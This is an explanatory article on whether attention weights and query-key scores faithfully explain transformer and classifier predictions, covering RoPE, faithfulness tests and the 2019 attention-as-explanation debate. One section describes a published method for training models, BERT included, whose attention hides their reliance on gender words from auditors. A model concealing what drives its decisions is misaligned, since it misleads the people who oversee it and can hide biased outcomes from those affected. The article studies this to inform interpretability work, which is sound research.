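# Attention weights and query-key scores as explanations of transformer behaviour

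## How a transformer computes attention, and where position enters

A transformer is a neural network that reads a sequence, usually text, and builds a representation of each word by drawing in information from other words. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation, and most large language models now use some version of it. Attention heads are the components that draw in the information. For each word, a head assigns a number between 0 and 1, called an attention weight, to every word it may read from, and these weights add up to 1.

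Attention weights look a lot like an explanation. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", and a head has put a weight of 0.8 on "France", the obvious reading is that the model answered "Paris" because of "France". Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention could make models easier to interpret, and pointed to heads whose weights seemed to follow the grammar and meaning of sentences. Researchers have argued since 2019 over whether the weights can be trusted as explanations.

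Query-key scores have since become a second candidate for explaining what a model does. *Listening to the Wise Few* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2024) uses a score calculated before the attention head brings in word order to work out which option a model favours in multiple-choice questions. This score and the attention weight start from the same vectors, but they can be highest for different words because the head brings in word order when it calculates the weight.

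### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or line breaks, and looks up a learned vector (an embedding) for each. The vectors go through a stack of layers; GPT-3 has 96. Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel, followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. Only the attention heads move information between tokens.

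*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each token the residual stream. Every layer reads from the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in, so at any depth the stream equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into probabilities for the next token.

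This matters when attention is read as explanation, because by the middle of the stack the vector at a line break carries much more than the fact that it is a line break. Earlier heads have added information about the surrounding text to it, and a head in layer 15 that puts most of its weight there is reading whatever has accumulated. Tulchinskii and colleagues rely on this when they use the line break after each answer option to represent the whole option.

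### One head, step by step

Heads in the same layer operate independently, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. Each head's queries and keys have fewer dimensions than the stream. In the original transformer, the residual stream had 512 dimensions, and each of the eight heads in a layer used 64-dimensional queries and keys.

Take one head, a current token at position $m$, and a token at position $n$ that is either earlier or the current token itself. Write $x_m$ and $x_n$ for the residual stream at those two places (most models rescale these vectors first, which changes nothing below). Three learned matrices produce a query, a key and a value:

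$$q_m = W_Q\,x_m, \qquad k_n = W_K\,x_n, \qquad v_n = W_V\,x_n$$

The query and the key settle how much the head reads from position $n$. The value is what it reads.

**Dot product.** The head multiplies the query and key coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The sum is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way, zero when they stand at right angles, and negative when they point apart. Elhage and colleagues write it without queries and keys at all:

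$$q_m^\top k_n = x_m^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_n$$

In this form the head applies one fixed, learned matching rule to a pair of residual stream vectors.

**Scaling.** The head divides the product by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the query and key. If the coordinates are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance $d$, so with 64 dimensions its typical size is about 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that products this large would push the softmax into a region where the gradients used in training almost vanish. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ brings the typical size back to 1.

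A language model is trained to predict each token from the ones before it, so a **causal mask** prevents each position from attending to later tokens. The mask replaces the scores of those tokens with minus infinity, which softmax then turns into weights of exactly zero.

**Softmax.** Call the scaled score $\ell_{m,n}$. The head exponentiates every score it has for position $m$ and divides each by the total:

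$$a_{m,n} = \frac{\exp(\ell_{m,n})}{\sum_{j \le m} \exp(\ell_{m,j})}$$

Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the token with the highest score gets the largest weight, but it does not preserve their size. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the weights unchanged, and a token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores as much as on its own. For example, if every token has a score of 2, each gets a weight of 0.5 when there are two tokens and 0.01 when there are a hundred. The weights must add up to 1 even when no earlier token is useful. This is one way to understand attention sinks, which are tokens (usually the first) that receive a large share of attention regardless of what the text is about.

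**Weighted sum.** Finally the head mixes the values in proportion to the weights, and a last learned matrix maps the mixture back into the residual stream at position $m$:

$$\text{output}_m = W_O \sum_{n \le m} a_{m,n}\,v_n$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that these formulas split into separable parts. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ control where the head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ control what it carries over. An attention weight belongs entirely to the first part, so a weight of 0.9 on "France" doesn't show whether the head copied the country's name, its language, or only the fact that the word is a proper noun.

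### Getting word order into the calculation

The dot product itself does not depend on the positions of the two tokens. Without positional information, a first-layer head at the full stop finds the same keys and values in "The dog bit the man." and "The man bit the dog." (treating "The" and "the" as one token), so it returns the same mixture. A transformer therefore normally needs a positional encoding, which represents where tokens are in the sequence. Designers have added this encoding at quite different points in the model.

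- **Absolute embeddings.** The original transformer adds to each token's embedding a vector that depends only on its position, either learned or built from sine and cosine waves. The two versions performed almost identically for Vaswani and colleagues.
- **ALiBi.** This method, from Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, uses no position vectors and instead subtracts from each query-key product a penalty that grows in proportion to distance, at a fixed rate that differs from head to head.
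- **T5 bias.** Google's T5 model adds a learned number to each query-key product, one number per distance, with far distances sharing the same one.
- **No positional encoding.** Language models with a causal mask and nothing else still pick up position: *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) reports that one can estimate a token's absolute position from such a model's internal vectors, and conjectures that the mask is responsible.

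Absolute embeddings add position to the residual stream at the start, so every query, key and value contains some positional information. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found that each key in the first layer of GPT-2 Small is close to the sum of one part from the token and one from the position. For the six heads Gibson studied, attention patterns rebuilt from these two parts typically misplaced only about 5% of the attention. With ALiBi and the T5 bias, position is easier to isolate because it is a separate term in the attention score and can be subtracted.

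Most current models do neither. In *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026) describe rotary position embedding (RoPE) as the dominant method in frontier language models and list Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 as examples. RoPE rotates the query and the key before the head multiplies them. Tulchinskii and colleagues read the score from just before that rotation, so the rotation's effect is worth deriving.

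### RoPE in two dimensions

Suppose a head has only two dimensions, so that a query and a key are arrows in a plane. The matrix that turns an arrow through an angle $\varphi$ is

$$R(\varphi) = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\varphi & -\sin\varphi \\ \sin\varphi & \cos\varphi \end{pmatrix}$$

RoPE fixes an angle $\theta$ per position. It turns the query at position $m$ through $m\theta$ and the key at position $n$ through $n\theta$, and the head then takes the dot product of the turned arrows:

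$$\big(R(m\theta)\,q_m\big)^\top \big(R(n\theta)\,k_n\big) = q_m^\top\, R(m\theta)^\top R(n\theta)\, k_n = q_m^\top\, R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\, k_n$$

The last step uses two facts about rotations. Transposing a rotation matrix reverses the rotation, so $R(m\theta)^\top = R(-m\theta)$. Applying one rotation after another adds their angles, which gives $n\theta - m\theta$, so the positions matter only through their difference. Moving both tokens 100 places further into the text turns both arrows by the same extra amount, so the angle between them doesn't change.

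The same result in terms of lengths and directions, which is the form Gopalakrishnan and colleagues use, is easier to picture. Let $\alpha_q$ and $\alpha_k$ be the directions in which the query and key point before any rotation. Then

$$q_m^\top\, R\big((n-m)\theta\big)\, k_n = |q_m|\,|k_n|\,\cos\big((n-m)\theta + \alpha_k - \alpha_q\big)$$

Without the rotation, the product would be $|q_m|\,|k_n|\cos(\alpha_k - \alpha_q)$. The rotation puts distance inside the cosine, with the directions that the head computed from the tokens. Position therefore can't be subtracted as a separate term, the way it can with ALiBi.

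### RoPE in a full head

A real head has $d$ dimensions, with $d$ even. RoPE splits them into $d/2$ pairs and treats each pair as its own plane with its own angle per position, $\theta_c = b^{-2(c-1)/d}$ for pair number $c$. The base $b$ is 10,000 in the standard version, and some models, Llama 3 among them, use 500,000. Stacking the small rotations along the diagonal of one large matrix $R(n-m)$ gives the quantity the head really feeds into softmax:

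$$\ell_{m,n} = \frac{q_m^\top\, R(n-m)\, k_n}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_{c=1}^{d/2} \big(q_m^{(c)}\big)^\top R\big((n-m)\theta_c\big)\, k_n^{(c)}$$

Here $q_m^{(c)}$ and $k_n^{(c)}$ are the two-number pieces of the query and key that belong to pair $c$. The two-dimensional result holds for each pair, so it also holds for the sum. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) gives a short proof that, for any learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ and fixed token vectors, the logit depends on position only through the offset $n-m$.

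The pairs rotate at very different speeds. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, give the fastest speed as 1 radian per token and the slowest as roughly 1/10,000 of a radian per token. The fastest pair completes a turn about every six tokens, while the slowest needs around 60,000. Over a distance of 100 tokens, the fastest pair completes nearly sixteen turns. The slowest rotates by about a hundredth of a radian, so its contribution to the dot product is almost what it would be without rotation. How much RoPE changes a score therefore depends on which pairs contain the largest components of the query and key. Some models leave part of the logit unrotated by design.

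Barbero and colleagues dispute the common claim that RoPE makes attention fade with distance. The fading appears if the query and key already point the same way, as earlier arguments assumed. For queries and keys drawn at random from a normal distribution, they prove that the expected logit is zero at every distance. They also prove that for any query and any chosen distance, there is a key whose weight peaks at that distance.

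RoPE is not applied to the values, as Press and colleagues point out, so it changes how much weight a head gives each token but adds no explicit position information to the head's output. Textbook formulas for RoPE pair coordinate 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, whereas *Dynamic Positional Attention Modulation for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a layout that pairs each coordinate in the first half of the vector with its counterpart in the second half. The algebra is the same either way, but someone who inspects single coordinates assuming the wrong layout will match up the wrong ones.

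### Three numbers for the same pair of tokens

A RoPE head thus offers three numbers for how strongly the token at position $m$ relates to the one at position $n$.

The **unrotated query-key score** is the dot product $q_m^\top k_n$ of the query and key before RoPE rotates them. Tulchinskii and colleagues call it the QK-score and omit the division by $\sqrt{d}$, which doesn't change any ranking. The model never computes this score as a separate step, so a researcher has to extract the query and key from the head before the rotation and take their dot product.

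The **attention logit** is $\ell_{m,n}$ as given above, with rotation and scaling included.

The **attention weight** is $a_{m,n}$, the logit after softmax, and the number that multiplies the value vector.

Terminology varies between papers. Gopalakrishnan et al. use "attention score" for the logit, while Tulchinskii et al. use it for the weight. Barbero et al. call the weight an "attention coefficient".

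A small example shows how query-key scores can differ before and after rotation. It uses a two-dimensional head with an angle of 0.5 radians per position. Before rotation, the query is $(1, 0)$ at position 4. Key A is $(2, 0)$ at position 1, a distance of 3, and key B is $(1.5, 0)$ at position 3, a distance of 1. For simplicity, the example leaves out the scaling and every other token, including the query's own.

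Before rotation, the query and both keys point the same way, so each dot product is the product of the two lengths, 2.0 for A and 1.5 for B. RoPE then rotates the query by 2.0 radians, key A by 0.5 and key B by 1.5. The angle between the query and A is now 1.5 radians, close to a right angle, so A's logit drops to $2\cos(1.5) \approx 0.14$. The angle between the query and B is only 0.5 radians, so B's logit is $1.5\cos(0.5) \approx 1.32$. B now has the higher logit, and softmax gives weights of about 0.24 for A and 0.76 for B.

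| | Key A (distance 3) | Key B (distance 1) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrotated query-key score | 2.0 | 1.5 | A |
| Attention logit | 0.14 | 1.32 | B |
| Attention weight | 0.24 | 0.76 | B |

Without the rotation, the weights would have been about 0.62 for A and 0.38 for B. With rotation, the farther token can still get the larger weight. If A is at a distance of 12, its angle is 6 radians, nearly a full turn, and its logit rises back to 1.92, well above B's. A real head adds up dozens of pairs that turn at different speeds, so its logits do not rise and fall this regularly.

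Softmax preserves order, so for a single query the logit and the attention weight always rank tokens the same way. If the unrotated score and the attention weight rank two visible tokens differently for the same query, the rotation reversed their order. Tulchinskii and colleagues acknowledge that the token with the highest score on their measure need not receive the most attention. None of the three numbers includes the value vector, so none of them measures how much A or B contributes to the head's output.

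### Faithful and plausible explanations

The best choice among these numbers depends on what the explanation is for. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards that researchers had often conflated. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can meet one standard without the other, and one that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

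Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with these highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights signal a correct answer. But the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither human approval nor user performance can establish faithfulness.

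They also argue that agreement with the correct answers cannot show that a method is faithful, because a faithful method must explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. An unrotated score that finds the right option where the model's output is wrong may therefore be very useful, but its accuracy is not evidence that it explains the output.

In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) lists attention weights among the methods researchers use to score how much each input token matters, and warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting the model's decision process. Jacovi and Goldberg hold that the inherent interpretability of attention, which some authors had taken for granted, is a claim that needs testing like any other.

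One kind of test removes the parts of the input that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. Researchers also do this inside the model by removing or zeroing a component, which is called ablation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which studies the explanations language models write about themselves, proposes instead that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. These tests can disagree, and no method is likely to pass all of them on every input. Jacovi and Goldberg think strict faithfulness will probably never be found, and call for judging faithfulness by degree, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

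Suppose that, of the two keys, A is the word a human reader would call relevant. It is then plausible to say that the head picked A, and the unrotated score supports this, but about three quarters of the head's mixture came from B. The attention weight is necessarily correct as a description of that one step, since it is the number the head multiplies by. An explanation of the model's answer must also cover what the values contained, what the other heads added, and what later layers did with the result.

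## The view that attention weights do not explain predictions, and the first replies

The argument over whether attention weights explain predictions began in 2019, with models much simpler than modern language models. Most had a single attention layer with one set of weights, directly before the output. If attention weights explain predictions in any model, they should in these, because no other heads contributed and no later layers changed the result. Several groups tested this and found that the weights explained predictions less well than most people had assumed.

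### The classifiers in the dispute

A typical model of this kind sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. A BiLSTM, which is a recurrent network, goes through the text word by word, once forwards and once backwards, and carries a running memory as it goes. For each word it produces a vector $h_t$, the hidden state. The attention layer gives each hidden state a weight $\alpha_t$, the weights add up to 1, and a linear layer turns the weighted sum into a prediction:

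$$\hat{y} = \sigma\Big(\theta^\top \sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ holds the learned parameters of that last layer, and $\sigma$ converts its output into a probability. Researchers would shade the highly weighted words in the printed text and treat them as the reasons for the prediction.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set two conditions that attention weights should meet to count as an explanation. The weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested this on seven binary classification tasks (film reviews, tweets, news, hospital discharge notes), two question-answering collections, and SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

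### Agreement with other measures of importance

Jain and Wallace compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how much a small change in the word changes the prediction when the attention weights are held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. Jain and Wallace compared the resulting word rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when the orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. Leaving ties aside, a $\tau$ of 0.4 means that two rankings order about 70% of word pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance.

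They also replaced the BiLSTM with an encoder that processes each word on its own, so that no hidden state contains information about neighbouring words. The table gives the mean $\tau$ for some of the tasks, with a range where the two classes differ.

| Task | Weights vs gradient, BiLSTM | Weights vs gradient, word-by-word encoder | Weights vs leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
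| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Anemia (hospital notes) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| bAbI task 2 (question answering) | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.11 |

The agreement is weak with the BiLSTM, and nearly disappears on the newsgroup posts, but it is decent with the word-by-word encoder. Both models use the same attention mechanism, so the weak agreement seems to come from how the BiLSTM changes the hidden states before they reach the attention layer.

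A long text contains hundreds of words that hardly matter, and their near-random ranking could lower $\tau$. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out, and those two agree with each other much better than either does with attention, except on SNLI. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, avoided the noise by looking only at the most influential word. They masked each word in turn, found the one whose loss reduced the model's confidence most, and recorded its rank by attention weight. On one of their tasks, the attention weights of an ordinary LSTM model did not focus on the words the model relied on. Training the attention on words that human annotators had marked made it more faithful and improved performance by 4 to 8 points.

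### Scrambled and adversarial weights

To test the other condition, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states, shuffled the attention weights among the words 100 times, and took the median change in the output. This change was tiny in many cases, even where the original weights had been concentrated on one or two words.

They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones while changing the output by at most 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets and reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when the two sets put weight on no words in common. For many texts, the search got close to that maximum.

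"Attention is not Explanation" illustrates this with a negative film review. The original weights highlight the word "waste", which seems a good reason for a negative verdict, while the substitute weights highlight "was". The model gives the review a 0.01 probability of being positive with either set of weights, and randomly shuffling the weights changes the output by a median of 0.006.

Unlike in the other tasks, moving the weights did change the prediction when the model decided from hospital notes that a patient had diabetes. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words in those notes are near-certain signs of diabetes, and that moving weight away from them changes the prediction sharply.

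### Removing items until the decision flips

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the hidden states, not the original words, by importance to the final decision. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the model chose another class. The models classified Yahoo questions by topic and IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews by rating, with five or ten classes per task. Some models attended to words, others to whole sentences.

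Removing the most heavily weighted item usually had more effect than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention weights reflect importance. But for the sentence-level recurrent models, it changed the decision in only about 9 to 14% of texts, even though those models typically attended over ten sentences or fewer. This is partly because texts can repeat information, as when a question about sport mentions sport in several sentences.

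Serrano and Smith then removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should change the decision after few removals. Attention usually needed fewer removals than a random order but more than a ranking by gradient. In every model with an encoder, texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those on which attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In several word-level recurrent models, the decision often didn't change until nearly all the items had been removed. Models with no encoder needed far fewer removals, and in those models attention did about as well as gradients or better.

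The comparison slightly favours the gradient. Serrano and Smith sorted items by the signed gradient of the model's chosen class, which put those that supported the decision first and those that counted against it last. Attention weights are never negative, so sorting by them can't separate the two groups.

### Why moving the weights can change so little

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found a simple explanation for most of this. Because the last layer is linear and the weights add up to 1, the model's raw output (before $\sigma$) is a weighted average of the outputs that each hidden state would give alone:

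$$W\sum_i \alpha_i h_i + b \;=\; \sum_i \alpha_i\,(W h_i + b)$$

A weighted average lies between its smallest and largest members, so if three words alone would give scores of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, no choice of attention weights can move the result outside that range. In an ordinary BiLSTM, the words' scores are similarly close in many texts because the recurrent memory spreads information about the sentiment along the sentence. Even the hidden state at "the" is nearly as negative as the one at "waste". On the AG News task, a single hidden state taken alone gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89.

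Tutek and Šnajder then trained the network with a penalty for hidden states that were far from the embedding of their own word. On AG News that average fell to 0.62, and predictions came to depend more on the weights. Shuffling the weights lowered the IMDB model's F1, a standard accuracy score, by 13 points without the penalty and by 43 points with it. With the weights unshuffled, the penalty lowered F1 by only about one point. The diabetes exception is also consistent with this explanation, because if only a few hidden states strongly indicate diabetes, weights that avoid them can't reproduce the prediction.

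Shuffling the weights may therefore leave the output unchanged because every position the layer could attend to contained the same answer. In that case, the weight on "waste" correctly records what the layer did but doesn't explain well why the review was classified as negative.

### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results as convincing. Their quarrel is with the substitute weights.

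Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the prediction, so shading "waste" as the reason is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers *an* explanation, which can be true without being the only one. The model also computed the weights on "waste" itself, using parameters it learned together with all the others, whereas the weights on "was" came from a separate search. Because that search can pick 179 weights (the average length of an IMDB review) for each review individually, and only has to match a single output number, it is almost bound to succeed.

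This seems right, since a second explanation does not refute the first, but a weaker objection remains. If the committee would have admitted the student whatever it had looked at, an unsuccessful applicant learns very little from "because of her grades". Wiegreffe and Pinter more or less grant this. They write that if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction, attention analysis does not capture how its inputs lead to its outputs. They therefore asked whether a real, trained model can do this, and proposed four tests, all on binary BiLSTM classifiers.

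Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same models with all attention weights fixed at the same value. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on Diabetes and from 0.938 to 0.899 on Anemia, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. They excluded the two news tasks from the debate, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". This removes some of the original evidence, including the newsgroup posts, where the correlations had looked worst.

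Training the same model eight times from different random seeds shows how much the attention weights vary when no adversary is trying to change them. On SST, a set of short film-review sentences, they barely changed. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the drastically different weights an adversary found for that class less impressive.

**Weights reused in a simpler network.** They imposed attention weights from outside on a network that processes each word separately. If the BiLSTM's attention weights were arbitrary, they should be useless to another network. The table gives F1 scores.

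| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights contain information about which words bear on the right answer. But the simple network's task score can't show whether the BiLSTM itself relied on those words, for the reason Jacovi and Goldberg gave about accuracy and faithfulness.

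**Adversaries trained as whole models.** The last row comes from this test. Instead of picking weights text by text, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete second model to match the first one's predictions while keeping its attention weights as far away as possible. The training loss for each text was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

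where $a$ is the adversary and $b$ the original, TVD is the distance between their predictions, KL is a measure of how far apart their weights are, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the training pushes the weights apart. This is a much fairer test, since one set of parameters now has to work for every text.

Such adversaries exist, but they are less extreme than the substitutes found separately for each text. On IMDB, an adversary at a divergence of 0.405 kept an F1 of 0.906. With the divergence near its maximum, F1 fell to about 0.885 on IMDB and from 0.78 to 0.64 on Diabetes. On SST, the weights could be changed almost arbitrarily without reducing performance.

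Wiegreffe and Pinter stress that the adversary's weights mostly do little to help the simple network, and on SST and IMDB are even worse than uniform ones. They conclude that ordinary training produces attention weights that carry real information. The same results also support the opposing view, because the IMDB adversary in the table kept an F1 of 0.905 at a divergence of 0.615. A complete, working model therefore classified reviews as well as the original while its weights emphasized words that were of little help to the simple network. Ordinary training produces informative weights, but the architecture does not guarantee them.

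Tutek and Šnajder doubt this test because an adversarial model that must copy the original model's mistakes will tend to rely on the same patterns in the data, which may keep its weights close to the original's for reasons unrelated to attention. They add that nobody can tell an adversarial set of weights from a second good explanation without knowing which words are reasonable evidence.

The kind of task also matters. In a wider comparison, *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that weights agreed with other importance measures on tasks with two input texts but not on tasks with one, according to a 2021 review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. The comparison included a manual check of 100 examples with original weights and 100 with shuffled ones. Shuffling left most predictions unchanged when the input was a single text, but not when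 it was a pair of texts, such as a question and a passage. The 2019 debate was mainly about single-text classification, which was probably the worst case for attention.

### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, examined the same weakness from an auditor's point of view. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, they found it unsurprising that substitute weights exist. They objected that nobody inspecting a model would ever see those weights, and they wanted models whose actual weights mislead.

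Their method adds one penalty to the training loss. Mark certain words as forbidden, for instance "she" and "Mr." in a system that screens job applicants, and let $m$ be a vector with a 1 for each forbidden word and a 0 for the rest. The penalty is

$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log\,(1 - \alpha^\top m)$$

The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 100%. It does not discourage the model from using those words to make its predictions.

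Pruthi and colleagues applied the penalty to recurrent models and also to BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions. BERT classifies a text from a special token at its start, and the penalty applied to that token's attention. They also blocked attention between forbidden and permitted words, so that the permitted words couldn't pick up the forbidden information. The table shows the version of BERT in which the penalty was based on the highest attention to forbidden words in any head.

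| Task (forbidden words) | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary training: accuracy, attention on them | With penalty: accuracy, attention on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician or surgeon (gender words) | 95.0% | 97.2%, 99.7% | 97.1%, under 0.001% |
| Gender of a biography's subject (pronouns) | 72.8% | 100%, 99.7% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| Film review plus an unrelated sentence (the review) | 50.4% | 90.8%, 96.2% | 90.7%, under 0.01% |

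The film-review row is the most striking. Without the review, the model can do no better than chance, so its 90.7% accuracy proves that it uses the review, even though almost none of its visible attention goes to it. The occupation row is weaker evidence, because removing the gender words lowers accuracy by only two points.

Pruthi and colleagues traced how some of the simpler models got round the penalty. The BiLSTM carried the information to neighbouring words before the attention step, so it still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time when the weights on pronouns were set to exactly zero. A model with no encoder couldn't do that, and its accuracy dropped to about 50% in the same check. It had instead learned to make the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that a very small weight still produced a large contribution.

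They also showed shaded biographies to three graduate students and asked whether gender had influenced each prediction. The students answered yes for 66% of the examples with ordinary attention and for none with the penalised model, although both models relied on gender. The students rated the misleading explanations 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness and the ordinary ones 3.00. Three readers is a very small sample, but the weights they saw for the penalised model showed no sign that it used gender.

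Low attention on a word therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores it, especially when the developer has an interest in the result. These findings don't show, however, that models give low attention to the words they rely on without being trained to do so.

### The direction of an influence

All the tests so far measure how much a word matters to a prediction. *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) added a test of whether the word supports the prediction or counts against it. Suppose a model gives a negative rating to a restaurant review that calls the service good and the food horrible garbage. "Good" and "horrible" may both get large attention weights, even though "good" counts against the negative rating.

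Their test takes the input item $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight, removes it, and records the change in the model's confidence in its original answer $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

If an explanation marks an item as supporting the answer, but removing it raises the model's confidence, the explanation has the direction wrong. Attention weights are never negative, so they mark every item as supporting the answer. Liu and colleagues removed items in three ways and averaged the results, because removing part of a text can confuse a model for unrelated reasons.

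Raw attention got the direction wrong in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews, 28% on AG News and 40% on VQA 2.0, a set of questions about pictures. Random guessing would be wrong in 50%. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut these error rates to 2%, 3% and 6%.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the sign of the gradient, but their own breakdown doesn't clearly support this. Using only the sign gave 16%, 18% and 27%, while using only the size gave 15%, 7% and 25%, which is as good or better (lower percentages are preferable). In these results, raw attention can't mark an item as opposing the answer, and it also quite often ranks the wrong item first. Tests that measure only importance did not reveal the problem, and raw attention scored respectably on some of them.

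### Which arguments carry over to transformers

Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter, and Tutek and Šnajder drew their main conclusions from recurrent classifiers. Serrano and Smith also tested convolutional models and models with no encoder, and said that multi-head attention and self-attention might behave differently. In July 2026, *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* still described the question as contested and said the earlier evidence came largely from encoder models doing classification.

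The shuffling and substitution figures don't transfer to transformers. They depend on one weighted average feeding one linear layer, whereas a transformer passes each head's output through more layers alongside the output of many other heads. There is some reason to expect attention weights to matter more in a transformer head. In the single-text classifiers, the query is usually a fixed set of learned numbers. A transformer head computes its query from the current token, which is closer to the two-text tasks, where shuffling did change the predictions. Serrano and Smith's flip test also needs rethinking, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and almost any disturbance might change its choice.

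The argument from mixed hidden states also applies to transformers, and is probably stronger there, because the residual stream collects information from other tokens at every layer. When Tutek and Šnajder stacked BiLSTM layers, shuffling the attention weights lowered the IMDB model's score by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, though they call these results far from conclusive. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, repeated the flip test with BERT as the encoder. Removing words in order of attention, they had to delete 59% of the text on average before BERT changed its decision, compared with 56% for an LSTM and 41% for a network that processes words separately. However, the weights came from an extra attention layer on top of BERT, so the result shows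 how BERT's mixing affects a later attention layer but doesn't test BERT's own heads.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections also apply to transformers. Overwriting a head's weights by hand creates a model that training never produced, and its behaviour may not be good evidence about the original. Their uniform baseline is easy to apply too. If replacing a head's weights with equal ones changes nothing, the head's pattern on that input needs no interpretation. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* uses an intervention on GPT-2, OPT and Llama 3.2 models that avoids part of the earlier problem. It first confirms that 16 to 24% of the attention has moved, and then checks whether behaviour changes in the direction predicted beforehand, which is a stricter test than checking for any change.

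*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why language models produce a word after being told not to. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. Attention at the moment of decision therefore didn't distinguish failure from success. However, these weights are averaged over all heads, which would hide one or two heads that behaved differently.

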